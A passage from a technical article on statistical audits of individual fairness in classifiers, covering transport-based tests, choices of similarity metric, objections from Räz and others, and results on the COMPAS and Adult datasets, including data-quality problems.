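Rescission would not end liability for disparate impact. The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into statute, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as the National Law Review article notes, and some states and cities are adding requirements such as bias audits for automated hiring tools. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate-impact case is on its way to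 the Supreme Court, which may change the law again. For now, an auditor who uses 1.25 should defend the number on its merits and not present it as a settled federal standard.

### When a classifier passes

An auditor who fails to reject $H_0$ has not shown that the classifier is fair. In the earlier example, the error rate rose by half in both samples, but the auditor could reject fairness only in the sample of 1,000 people, not in the sample of 200. If passing the test were enough for approval, a classifier's owner would have an incentive to supply as little audit data as possible.

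To support a claim of fairness, the auditor has to reverse the burden of proof and test $\psi(f_*) \ge \delta$ against $\psi(f_*) < \delta$. They can conclude that the audit value is within the tolerance if the upper confidence limit is below it:

$$\psi(f_n) - \frac{c^*_{\alpha}}{\sqrt{n}} < \delta.$$

For the loss-ratio test, the corresponding condition is $S_n + zV_n/\sqrt{n} < \delta$. The table applies both limits to hypothetical figures for an audit like the one of COMPAS, with free moves, a loss of 1 for each error and a tolerance of 0.0365. Each limit has a 5 percent chance of error.

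| People | FaiTH statistic | Lower limit | Upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.0425 | 0.0775 | above the tolerance |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.0175 | 0.0425 | undecided |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.0328 | 0.0472 | undecided |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.0237 | 0.0363 | within the tolerance |

The second and third classifiers would both pass the original test, although the third's statistic is above the tolerance. The auditor needs nearly 1,900 people to clear a classifier whose statistic is 0.03.

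An upper limit also requires a complete search, because an incomplete one can make both the computed increase and the upper limit too low. The loss-ratio test can therefore show at most that a particular search, with a particular transport penalty and stopping time, raised the loss by less than the tolerance. Even this conclusion needs caution when a few ratios are enormous, because a sample that misses them will have too low an average and standard deviation. The finite version by Xue and colleagues is more reliable here, because the auditor can check every possible case.

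## Choosing the measure of similarity, and what happens when it is wrong

Suppose a bank approves every salaried applicant and refuses every self-employed one, although all would repay. Half the applicants are self-employed, so the average loss is 0.5. If the metric ignores sex but counts employment, no move of zero distance raises the loss, so the audit value at a zero budget is 0. If the metric ignores employment as well, the auditor can change every salaried applicant to self-employed within the same budget. This raises the average loss to 1, so the audit value is 0.5. The bank and the data are the same in both audits, and the results differ only because the auditors disagree about whether self-employment is a good reason to refuse a loan.

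Statistics can't settle that disagreement. Xue and colleagues let the auditor choose any metric, so the auditor makes most of the moral judgement in an audit before querying the classifier.

### Rules written by an expert

The simplest metric is a rule that names the attributes that should not matter, so anyone can read it and object to it. In the COMPAS audit, defendants who differ only in race or sex are at distance zero, and all other pairs are infinitely far apart.

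It is also all or nothing, so if a defendant aged 44 and one aged 46 fall into different age bands, the auditor can never compare them, even if they match in every other way. The rule also misses proxies, features that carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. If a lender's classifier never receives the applicant's sex, swapping the recorded sex does not change its output, but the classifier may still penalise long career breaks, which are more common among women.

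### The sensitive subspace

Yurochkin and colleagues deal with proxies by estimating which combinations of features reveal the protected attribute. They fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, that predicts the attribute from the other features. Its coefficients form a vector $a$, which points in the direction in which the predicted odds of being, say, a woman rise fastest. The metric then ignores differences in that direction:

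$$d(x,x')^2 = \langle x-x',\, P(x-x')\rangle, \qquad P = I - \frac{aa^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ removes the part of a difference that lies along $a$ and keeps the rest.

Take two features, the length of career breaks and savings, both measured in standard deviations. Suppose the regression gives career breaks a weight of 4 and savings a weight of −3. The vector $(4,-3)$ has length 5, so its direction is $(0.8, -0.6)$, and

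$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For two applicants whose career breaks differ by $v_1$ and whose savings differ by $v_2$, the squared distance works out as $(0.6v_1 + 0.8v_2)^2$. Here are three people compared with an average applicant:

| Career breaks | Savings | Ordinary squared distance | Squared distance in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 |
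| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| +0.6 | +0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The auditor can move the average applicant to the first person without using any of the transport budget. If the classifier does much worse on that person, the audit value rises, even though the classifier doesn't receive sex as an input.

An attribute with more than two values gives one coefficient vector per value, and the metric ignores differences along any linear combination of these vectors. If the data include the attribute itself, the auditor also adds that column's direction to the subspace. Yurochkin and colleagues note that the auditor needs to know the attribute only for a small subset of people, and only while estimating the metric, which helps when privacy rules restrict such data.

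A test on the Adult data checked whether the method also covers attributes that nobody had listed as sensitive, in this case whether a married person is recorded as a husband or a wife. The test used two copies of each person, one as a husband and one as a wife, and counted how often a classifier gave both the same prediction. An ordinary neural network did so for 84.8 percent of the pairs, and a network trained to be fair under the subspace metric did so for 93.4 percent.

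The method can also ignore differences that matter. Two women may differ by exactly $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the one with lower savings may well be a worse risk. The metric still places them at distance zero, so an audit can count a lender's sensible use of savings as unequal treatment.

### Groups of comparable cases

Sometimes nobody has recorded the protected attribute, but an expert can name cases that should be comparable. Yurochkin and colleagues treat each case's features as the sum of a sensitive part, a relevant part and noise. Members of a comparable group share nearly the same relevant part, so subtracting the group's average from each member's features mostly removes that part. The directions in which the remainder varies most form the sensitive subspace.

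They tried this on a classifier that rates words as positive or negative, where people's names should not affect the rating. They defined the subspace in one version with an expert's list of 94 names, and in the other with 50 directions extracted from about 11,000 baby names popular in New York City. They trained a classifier under each metric and measured the gap in average sentiment between typically White and typically African-American names. The gap fell from 7.01 to 0.11 with the expert's list and to 0.30 with the baby names.

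The expert's list had an advantage because the test used the same 94 names. On a pair of sentences without names, one proposing Italian food and the other Mexican, the baby names worked better, reducing the original gap of 4.10 to 0.23, compared with 1.11 for the expert's list. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting" and warn that very specific expert knowledge may not generalise. An auditor who uses a short list of sensitive items may likewise miss unequal treatment involving items that are not on it.

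### Asking people who is similar

Other methods learn the metric from human judgements. People find it hard to put a number on the distance between two defendants, but they can often say which of two defendants is more like a third. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) reports that Ilvento (2019) used such comparisons to derive an approximate metric. Wang and co-authors (2019) studied human supervision for a COMPAS metric, and Mukherjee and co-authors (2020) presented two ways of learning metrics from data. Yeom and Fredrikson also describe a method by Jung and co-authors that imposes people's judgements on the classifier directly, without using a metric, because those judgements may not be consistent with any metric.

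*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) returns to the three-person question to estimate a metric of the same matrix form as the subspace metric. It allows for inconsistent answers with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. If the score is minus the squared distance, a person faced with squared distances of 1 and 2 picks the closer candidate about 73 percent of the time. Olson and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges quickly to the true metric if people answer according to the model. In their experiments, fairness under the estimated metric was enough for similar fairness under the true one.

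Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of such a metric, because doubling every distance doesn't change who is closer to whom. The Bradley–Terry model gets the scale from how consistently people answer. An auditor has to be careful with these units because the transport budget is measured in them too, and people's consistency has no obvious connection with how much difference in treatment is acceptable.

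Surveys can also help decide which features belong in the metric. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment on risk scores for reoffending. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a candidate metric rates as very similar but whose risk scores differ widely, and they judge whether the difference is fair. If the metric is good, they should find the difference unfair. Their judgements give each metric a "badness" score, and if adding race makes that score significantly worse, the researchers conclude that the metric should leave race out. This gives the public a say, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, but a majority of crowdworkers can share a prejudice.

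### Causal metrics

A change of sex on a form leaves everything else on the form alone. In life, sex may have affected the applicant's education and income too. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, build a metric that takes this into account. They start from a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each feature arises from its causes. One of their examples is

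$$E = G + U_E, \qquad I = G + 2E + U_I,$$

where $G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, $E$ is education, $I$ is income, and $U_E$ and $U_I$ stand for a person's own talents. All the units are arbitrary.

Under the equations, a man with $E = 1$ and $I = 1$ has talents $U_E = 0$ and $U_I = -2$. A woman with the same talents would have $E = 0$ and $I = -2$. She is his counterfactual twin, so a causal metric must place the two at distance zero. The distance must also stay small when talents change slightly. Ehyaei and colleagues show that measuring the distance between people's talents, and ignoring $G$, meets both requirements.

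A simple swap of sex would instead compare the man with a woman who also has $E = 1$ and $I = 1$. Under these equations her talents are 1 and −1, each one unit higher than his. A classifier that treats the two alike passes the swap test but undervalues her according to the causal model.

The subspace metric can also go wrong here. With plenty of data, a logistic regression on this population would put the log-odds of being a man at $I - E - 1$, because people with a high income for their education are more likely to be men. The metric would then ignore the direction $(-1, 1)$ in education and income. The man and his twin differ by $(-1, -3)$, so their ordinary squared distance is 10. The subspace metric reduces it only to 8, because the regression finds the features that best predict sex, and these may be quite different from the features that sex affects.

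Causal metrics need strong assumptions. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that each talent term adds to the effect of the other causes and that no hidden factor influences several features at once. They acknowledge that real causal relationships may not be additive. The moral dispute over who counts as similar also becomes a dispute over the equations. A lender could object that the twin's lower income makes her less likely to repay, whatever caused it, but the transport audit keeps the man's label when it changes his features to hers.

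### How an error in the metric affects the audit value

Xue and colleagues prove that the FaiTH statistic changes little if the metric changes little. Let $c$ and $c_*$ be the transport costs under two metrics, and $\psi$ and $\psi_*$ the resulting audit values. Suppose no distance under either metric exceeds $D$, the two costs never differ by more than $\eta D^2$, and the loss is $L$-Lipschitz under both metrics. Then

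$$|\psi - \psi_*| \le \frac{L\eta D^2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

The proof uses the dual. Let $\nu_*$ be the optimal price under $c_*$. Any price gives an upper limit on $\psi$, including this one, so

$$\psi \le \nu_*\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sup_x\big[\ell(x,y_i) - \ell(x_i,y_i) - \nu_* c(x,x_i)\big].$$

Replacing $c$ with $c_*$ changes each bracket by at most $\nu_*\eta D^2$. After the replacement, the right side is the dual formula for $\psi_*$, so $\psi \le \psi_* + \nu_*\eta D^2$. The optimal multiplier $\nu_*$ is at most $L/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which gives the bound in one direction. Exchanging the two metrics gives the bound in the other direction.

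How useful is it? Both audit values lie between 0 and $L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so they can't differ by more than $L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ anyway. The theorem adds something only if $L\eta D^2/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is below $L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which means $\eta D^2 < \varepsilon$. The largest error in the squared distances has to be smaller than the budget. With $L = D = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible audit value | Bound on the change |
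|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.316 |

An auditor who chooses a small budget to compare only very similar people therefore needs a very accurate metric. For metrics in matrix form, Yurochkin and colleagues show that $\eta$ is at most the size of the error in the matrix. If the metric ignores a single direction and the estimate of that direction is off by 5 degrees, the error is $\sin 5°$, or 0.087. The budget would then have to exceed $0.087D^2$, which is enough to move everybody nearly 30 percent of the way across the data.

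The training guarantee of Ehyaei and colleagues allows for an estimated causal metric. With squared distances, its term for the error in that metric is also proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The Lipschitz assumption again fails when a classifier uses an attribute that the metric ignores. The COMPAS rule does this and also involves infinite distances, so the theorem doesn't cover it. When the assumption fails, a small error in the metric can change the audit value a great deal. Suppose every audit case has a loss of 0 and a counterpart with a loss of 1 who differs only in dialect. If the metric ignores dialect, the audit value is 1 at any budget. If the metric instead sets the squared distance between counterparts to 0.01, a budget of 0.001 covers only a tenth of the moves, and the audit value is 0.1.

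### Rotating the metric by 5 and 10 degrees

Maity and colleagues simulated the effect of a wrong metric, using their loss-ratio test rather than the FaiTH statistic. They generated 400 points on a plane in two groups that differ mainly in the first coordinate, with about a tenth of the points in the smaller group. They tested a grid of logistic classifiers whose weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ on the two coordinates ranged from −4 to 4. The correct metric ignores the first coordinate, so a fair classifier has $\theta_1 = 0$.

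Under the correct metric, the test statistic rose as $\theta_1$ moved away from zero and did not depend on $\theta_2$. With a tolerance of 1.25, the test accepted values of $\theta_1$ up to about 1.5. Maity and colleagues then rotated the ignored direction by 5 and by 10 degrees. The test began to reject some classifiers with large $\theta_2$, but it still identified $\theta_1 = 0$ as fair.

Both results follow from the slope of the classifier's score along the direction of free moves. After a rotation by $\beta$, free moves go along $(\cos\beta, -\sin\beta)$, so the score changes by $\theta_1\cos\beta - \theta_2\sin\beta$ per unit moved. Suppose the test still rejects when the absolute value of this slope exceeds about 1.5. At 10 degrees, the classifier with weights $(1, -4)$ has a slope of 1.68, so the test rejects it, although it would pass under the correct metric. The classifier with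 weights $(2, 4)$ has a slope of only 1.28 and passes, although it should fail, so a wrong metric can cause false alarms and hide unfairness in the same audit.

The fair classifier $(0, 4)$ has a slope of 0.69, and the test does not reject it. With $\theta_1 = 0$, the test would not reject until $\theta_2$ reached about 8.6, far outside the grid. The reassuring result for fair classifiers therefore depends partly on the range of weights that Maity and colleagues tried.

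(The rotated metric they print gives squared differences in the first coordinate a weight of $\sin^2\!\beta$ and those in the second a weight of $\cos^2\!\beta$. It lacks the cross term of a true rotation and leaves no direction free. It would give the test hardly any new reason to reject classifiers with large $\theta_2$, so a true rotation fits the reported results better.)

Maity and colleagues also prove a robustness theorem for the loss ratio, but its bound grows exponentially with the length of the search. At the simulation's settings, the exponential factor alone exceeds $10^{30}$. The bound is also proportional to the square root of the error in the metric, so that error must shrink faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people audited, to be negligible compared with the sampling error. A metric estimated from $m$ labelled cases typically has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$,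 so an audit of 1,000 people would need a metric estimated from well over a million labelled cases.

### Objections to similarity as a basis for fairness

Some would object to the individual fairness condition even if the metric were perfectly accurate. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023), Räz argues that a classifier can meet the condition and still be rigged against a group. The condition only limits how far apart the outputs of similar people may be, so someone can still push outputs closer together or reverse their order.

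Suppose an employer scores job applicants from 0 to 1, and 40 percent of group A but only 10 percent of group B score between 0.4 and 0.5, spread evenly. The two groups have equal shares above 0.5. The employer gives everyone in that range a score of 0.4 and lowers all higher scores by 0.1 to close the gap this leaves in the scores. No two people's scores end up further apart, so the scores still satisfy the condition. But group A's average falls by 0.015 more than group B's. The employer could also "fold" the range, so that the best applicants in it get the lowest scores. Räz proves that folding also satisfies the condition and doubles the extra harm to group A, here to 0.03.

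The transport audit also misses these manipulations. If the loss is the absolute difference between the score and a 0 or 1 label, the manipulated scores still obey the limit $\psi \le L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with the original $L$. The average loss may rise, but the audit value measures only the increase in loss from moving people. Räz recommends combining individual fairness with group measures and, where order matters, requiring that the order of scores be preserved. Comparing the average scores of the two groups would reveal both manipulations.

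Räz also argues that if the data are detailed enough to tell everyone apart, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1, then every classifier whose outputs differ by at most 1 is individually fair. In a transport audit with this metric, a budget of 0.01 could move only 1 percent of the mass. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the audit value could not exceed 0.01, however badly the classifier behaved. By contrast, a metric that puts everyone at distance 0 allows only classifiers that treat everyone identically, so an owner who controls the metric can obtain almost any verdict.

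Räz also discusses Binns's view that individual fairness is a kind of group fairness because it groups people with the same recorded features. Räz replies that this depends on how many features the data include, since with enough of them no two people share a group. Räz reports Fleisher's separate concern that some outcomes may be incommensurable, in which case no single number can measure how far apart they are.

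Defenders of individual fairness can answer that the dependence on a metric is deliberate. Dwork and colleagues called their approach "fairness through awareness" because it forces people to state which differences they consider relevant. A bank that wants self-employment to count has to say so, and its critics can then dispute that claim. Räz grants that explicit choices are valuable but asks why they have to take the form of distances. For a transport audit, the reason is partly practical, since the transport cost and the budget both depend on distances.

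Yeom and Fredrikson suggest starting from the classifier and finding the smallest metric under which it is individually fair, then asking people whether that metric is reasonable. They think it may be easier to judge a metric than to invent one. Among all possible metrics, the smallest is just the difference between the classifier's outputs, which adds no new information, so they restrict the search to weighted distances on the features. For a linear score, the answer is the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by the absolute value of its coefficient. If a lender's score is 0.5 times income minus 0.2 times career breaks, a critic can see that career breaks count for two fifths as much as income, and can object.

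This works less well for neural networks, whose smallest metrics are hard to compute. Yeom and Fredrikson instead average a network's decisions over random changes to the input, which guarantees fairness under a metric chosen beforehand. Proxies remain a problem with either method. A weight of zero on sex shows that the score does not use sex directly, but the critic still has to recognise that the weight on career breaks may let sex affect the score indirectly.

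## What the audits found on the COMPAS and Adult data

The COMPAS data describe defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received a risk score in 2013 or 2014. Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica matched the scores with records of later arrests, and in 2016 they reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, disputed this. ProPublica published its data, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) calls perhaps the most widely used in algorithmic fairness.

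Xue and colleagues audited classifiers that they had trained themselves on a handful of features from ProPublica's data. Their abstract says the audit reveals gender and racial biases in Northpointe's instrument, but they never audited that instrument, which calculates its scores from a survey of more than 130 questions. Their results show what common training methods do with these records and are not direct evidence about Northpointe's scores.

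### Five classifiers trained on the COMPAS data

Xue and colleagues trained each classifier on 70 percent of the data, audited it on the other 30 percent, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Each error counted as a loss of 1. Race or sex could change freely, no other changes were allowed, and the tolerance was 0.0365.

They started with an ordinary logistic regression. Three more classifiers came from methods that aim at group fairness. Reweighting changes how much each training case counts, and "fair representations" transforms the features to hide the protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model that tries to guess the protected attribute from its predictions. Xue and colleagues chose the fifth classifier with the help of the audit itself. The table gives averages over the 50 repetitions:

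| Classifier | FaiTH statistic | 95% interval | Accuracy | Average odds difference | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.67 | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Fair representations | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.66 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
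| Selected with the audit | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.66 | −0.19 | −0.22 |

The last two columns measure group fairness, and zero is best. The statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. The average odds difference calculates the same gap separately for people who reoffended and people who did not, then averages the two. Xue and colleagues don't specify whether the groups are races or sexes.

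On average, the lower confidence limit exceeds the tolerance for every classifier except the last, so Xue and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the first four are fair. But the lower limit for logistic regression averaged 0.05 and typically varied by 0.02, so some of the 50 audits may well have ended without a rejection. The limit for fair representations varied even more.

### What the statistic counts when moves are free

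With these settings the budget plays no part, and the FaiTH statistic has a simple meaning. Each defendant can move only among the four combinations of race and sex. If the classifier makes the same prediction for all four, no move changes the loss. If it doesn't, everybody it gets right has a counterpart with the opposite prediction. That prediction is wrong for the same label, so moving there raises the loss from 0 to 1. Hence

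$$\psi = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } h(x') \ne y_i \text{ for some counterpart } x' \text{ of } x_i\,\}.$$

The statistic is the share of people classified correctly whose counterpart of another race or sex is misclassified.

The statistic leaves out people the classifier gets wrong, even if their race or sex determined the prediction. The share of defendants for whom race or sex can change the prediction is therefore larger than the statistic. If the logistic regression was as accurate for these defendants as for everybody else, their share was about 9 percent, which is the statistic (0.06) divided by the accuracy (0.67). Under the same assumption, the share for adversarial debiasing was about 28 percent.

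Because the statistic is a proportion, an auditor can check the published intervals with the standard binomial formula. Xue and colleagues don't state the size of their audit sample, but the survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists a version of the data with 6,167 people, and 30 percent of that is about 1,850. For a proportion of 0.06, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94/1850} = 0.0055$, and the 95 percent interval is 0.049 to 0.071. For adversarial debiasing, the interval is 0.162 to 0.198. Both match the published intervals after rounding, so the special bootstraps made no practical difference here.

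The standard error is much smaller than the variation between repetitions, which was about 0.02 for logistic regression and 0.06 for adversarial debiasing. Each repetition trained a new classifier, and the interval covers only the sampling error in auditing one of them. An auditor who finds a value of 0.18 for one classifier can't assume that the same training method will produce a similar value next time.

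### Reading the transport plan

Xue and colleagues show the optimal plan for one logistic regression as two heat maps, one for defendants who reoffended and one for those who did not. Each cell gives the number of people of one race and sex with a certain feature after the moves, minus the number before.

Among the reoffenders over 45, the plan moves 31 Black men and 19 white men. The classifier correctly predicted that these 50 men would reoffend, but it would have predicted that they would not if they had been white women, or in four cases Black women. The audit covers about 1,850 people, so these men alone account for an increase of 0.027. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern among reoffenders with more than three prior crimes or a felony charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the plan moves young white men, white women and Black women to Black men, for whom the classifier wrongly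 predicts a new offence. The researchers conclude that the classifier favours white women and disfavours Black men, in line with earlier findings on the data.

No mass moved among people aged 25 to 45 or those with one to three prior crimes. This shows only that race and sex did not reverse any of the classifier's correct predictions for these groups, although Xue and colleagues infer that it treated them fairly. An ordinary logistic regression adds the same amount to everybody's score for a given race or sex. Suppose being a Black man instead of a white woman adds 0.5, and the classifier predicts a new offence whenever the score is above zero. A Black man with a score of 0.2 would drop to −0.3 as a white woman, and the classifier would no longer predict a new offence. A Black man with a score of 1.5 would drop to 1.0 and keep the same prediction, although his estimated probability of reoffending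 would fall from 82 to 73 percent. A judge who saw the probabilities would see that difference, but an auditor would need a loss based on probabilities instead of errors to detect it.

The plan has to move all 50 men, and it moves 46 to white women and four to Black women. This split doesn't measure how differently the classifier treats the two groups of women. If the classifier would get both a white and a Black woman with the same record wrong, either destination raises the loss by 1, so the solver's choice is arbitrary. With only 72 possible inputs, the auditor can print the prediction for each and compare counterparts directly.

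Xue and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use such findings to advise a classifier's owner without handing over the audit data. For example, the auditor could tell the owner that the problem involves older men and not people in their thirties.

### Choosing a model with the audit

An owner can also run the test before choosing a classifier. Xue and colleagues fitted a series of logistic regressions with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. A heavier penalty sets more coefficients to zero, so the classifier uses fewer features. For each classifier, they calculated the lower confidence limit of the audit value on separate validation data, and they discarded those with a limit above 0.0365. From the rest, they chose the one with the fewest validation errors.

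The chosen classifiers had an average FaiTH statistic of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary logistic regression, and were only one percentage point less accurate. The selection rule is lenient because a small validation set makes it hard to reject anything, but the result still holds because even the average upper limit on the audit data was below the tolerance.

In the run that Xue and colleagues describe in detail, the chosen classifier used six variables, keeping race but dropping sex. It could pass the audit because race decided few predictions, even though race affected every score. The owner could have passed more easily by removing both race and sex from the inputs. The FaiTH statistic would then be exactly zero, even if the classifier relied heavily on proxies for race.

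### The Adult audit

In the Adult study, the classifiers predict who earns more than $50,000 without seeing race or sex, so swapping those attributes would have revealed nothing. Maity and colleagues used the subspace metric instead. They randomly split the 45,222 people ten times, each time training on 80 percent and auditing on the rest.

They compared four classifiers. The baseline was a small neural network, and "projection" was the same kind of network with the sensitive directions removed from its inputs. Reductions is a group-fairness method, which they used to limit the differences in error rates between groups. SenSR is the training method of Yurochkin and colleagues, which minimises the worst-case loss within a transport budget. $T_n$ is the lower confidence limit for the average loss ratio, $\tilde{T}_n$ is the corresponding limit for the error rates, and the tolerance for both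 was 1.25:

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Odds difference, sex | Odds difference, race | $T_n$ | Rejected | $\tilde{T}_n$ | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.817 | −0.151 | −0.061 | 3.676 | 10 of 10 | 2.262 | 10 of 10 |
| Projection | 0.825 | −0.147 | −0.053 | 1.660 | 9 of 10 | 1.800 | 8 of 10 |
| Reductions | 0.800 | 0.001 | −0.027 | 5.712 | 10 of 10 | 3.275 | 10 of 10 |
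| SenSR | 0.765 | −0.074 | −0.048 | 1.021 | 0 of 10 | 1.081 | 0 of 10 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners. It is more informative than ordinary accuracy here because only about a quarter of the people earn more than $50,000.

The group-fairness method nearly eliminated the odds difference between the sexes but had the worst audit results. Its comparison with the baseline is more reliable for error rates than for loss ratios. The loss-ratio statistic $T_n$ had a standard deviation of more than 2 across the ten repetitions for both classifiers, as large as the difference between their averages. A few people with tiny initial losses probably caused much of that variation. The error-rate statistic $\tilde{T}_n$ had standard deviations of only about 0.35, and its averages differed by 1.0.

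Two things could explain the rejections of the projected network, which should not respond to movement in the sensitive directions. First, Maity and colleagues estimated those directions from the training data for the network and again from the test data for the audit. The two estimates will not match exactly, so some moves that the audit counts as zero distance still change the network's output. Second, the search also makes small moves in the other directions, which can raise the loss. The rejections are therefore weak evidence that the projected network treats men and women with similar records differently.

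SenSR passed every time but had the lowest balanced accuracy, about five percentage points below the baseline. It also had an advantage, because its training uses the same kind of metric as the audit and a similar search. Passing therefore shows that the training achieved its aim on new people, but does not independently test whether that aim was the right one. The earlier test with husbands and wives is closer to an independent test, because the metric did not explicitly treat them as comparable.

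Maity and colleagues repeated the study on the COMPAS data, this time with race and sex among the inputs:

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Odds difference, sex | Odds difference, race | $T_n$ | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.675 | 0.218 | 0.260 | 2.385 | 10 of 10 |
| Projection | 0.641 | 0.039 | 0.227 | 1.161 | 2 of 10 |
| Reductions | 0.652 | −0.014 | 0.037 | 1.763 | 10 of 10 |
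| SenSR | 0.640 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 1.098 | 0 of 10 |

Here the group-fairness method scored better than the baseline, though the test still rejected it every time. Projection did almost as well as SenSR in the audit and had about the same accuracy. Neither reduced the odds difference between races much, so someone who cares about that gap would not accept either classifier on the audit result alone.

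### Why group-fairness methods often scored worse

A simple model shows how the conflict arises. Suppose a risk score is $r + b$ for members of group A and $r$ for everyone else, where $r$ depends only on a person's record. Group A has more prior arrests, so its average $r$ is 0.6 higher. An ordinary classifier might have $b = 0.2$. The groups' average scores then differ by 0.8, and the scores of two people with the same record but from different groups differ by 0.2. To make the averages equal, $b$ has to be −0.6, but then the scores of those two people differ by 0.6.

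The outcome depends on the ordinary classifier's value of $b$. If $b$ were 0.9, the same correction would reduce the difference between people with the same record from 0.9 to 0.6, improving both group fairness and individual fairness.

The reweighted classifier that Xue and colleagues inspected fits the first case. It had small group gaps and a large coefficient on race. Maity and colleagues conjecture that something similar happened on Adult, where Reductions may balance outcomes by treating similar people from different groups differently. The classifier could not use race or sex directly, but it could use proxies, such as whether a married person is recorded as a husband or a wife. Their COMPAS result may be an example of the second case, since the baseline there could use race and sex directly and already had large group gaps.

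An earlier experiment by Yurochkin and colleagues points to the same conflict without a transport audit. On the Adult data, adversarial debiasing roughly halved the gap between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised people correctly. But the debiased classifier gave the husband and wife versions of the same person the same prediction 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for the baseline.

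Individual and group fairness do not always conflict. On COMPAS, fair representations had nearly the same FaiTH statistic as ordinary logistic regression and much smaller group gaps. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) describes an experiment with toxic-comment classifiers built on the language model BERT. One version was trained with SenSeI, the individual-fairness method of Yurochkin and Sun, and another with group constraints. Both methods improved individual and group fairness measures, though the standard version remained the most accurate.

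### Problems with the COMPAS and Adult data

Barenstein found a serious error in the COMPAS file that most researchers use. ProPublica measured reoffending within two years, and its arrest records ended around the start of April 2016, so it should have left out everyone scored after 1 April 2014. It left out those who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. The error raised the two-year reoffending rate in the file from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

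The inflated reoffending rate may have only a modest effect on the audit of a given classifier. If 8 percent of reoffenders and 4 percent of the others are correctly classified and have a misclassified counterpart, the FaiTH statistic is 0.058 at the inflated rate and 0.054 at the corrected one. But researchers also train classifiers on the file, and a classifier trained on too many reoffenders will predict too many new offences.

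Other problems are harder to correct. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that the labels record arrests, not offences. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a prediction can count as correct because of biased policing. The transport audit can't detect this because it takes the labels as given and keeps them fixed when it moves people. Researchers also see outcomes only for people who were free to reoffend, and judges' decisions on detention may differ by race.

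Prior arrests have the same weakness as the labels. Bao and colleagues cite a former public defender in New Orleans who said that three past arrests suggested little about a Black man except that he lived in the city, but suggested real trouble in a white man. The COMPAS metric rules out comparing people in different bands of prior crimes. Someone who accepts the public defender's point would call a Black man with several arrests similar to a white man with fewer, and might see a correction for race as fair treatment. The group-fairness methods' poor audit results depend on rejecting that view.

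Results on these data also depend heavily on chance. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the error rates for each group varied greatly between training runs of models on COMPAS. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates between groups to between 1.8 and 3 percent, far below many published figures. The FaiTH statistic also varied widely between repetitions. Such variation is a reason to distrust comparisons that use a single trained model.

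The Adult data come from a 1994 census survey. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) objects mainly to the data's $50,000 income threshold. The median income was then $26,000, and only 11 percent of women and 12 percent of Black people earned more than $50,000. A classifier can therefore be accurate on both groups by predicting low incomes for nearly everyone in them. An ordinary logistic regression classifies 92.7 percent of women and 91.4 percent of Black people correctly, compared with 85 percent of everyone. This reverses the more common pattern, in which classifiers are less accurate on disadvantaged groups.

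The threshold also affects how methods compare. When Ding and colleagues moved it to around $25,000, making groups equal reduced accuracy much more than at $50,000. The threshold probably affects the loss-ratio test as well, because people the classifier confidently and correctly marks as low earners have very small initial losses, which inflate the ratio. Maity and colleagues used only the standard threshold. Ding and colleagues offer replacement data from newer surveys, including an income task with 1.66 million people and a choice of thresholds. They found that fairness results vary greatly between states, so even a careful audit on national data may not describe how a classifier behaves in a particular state.

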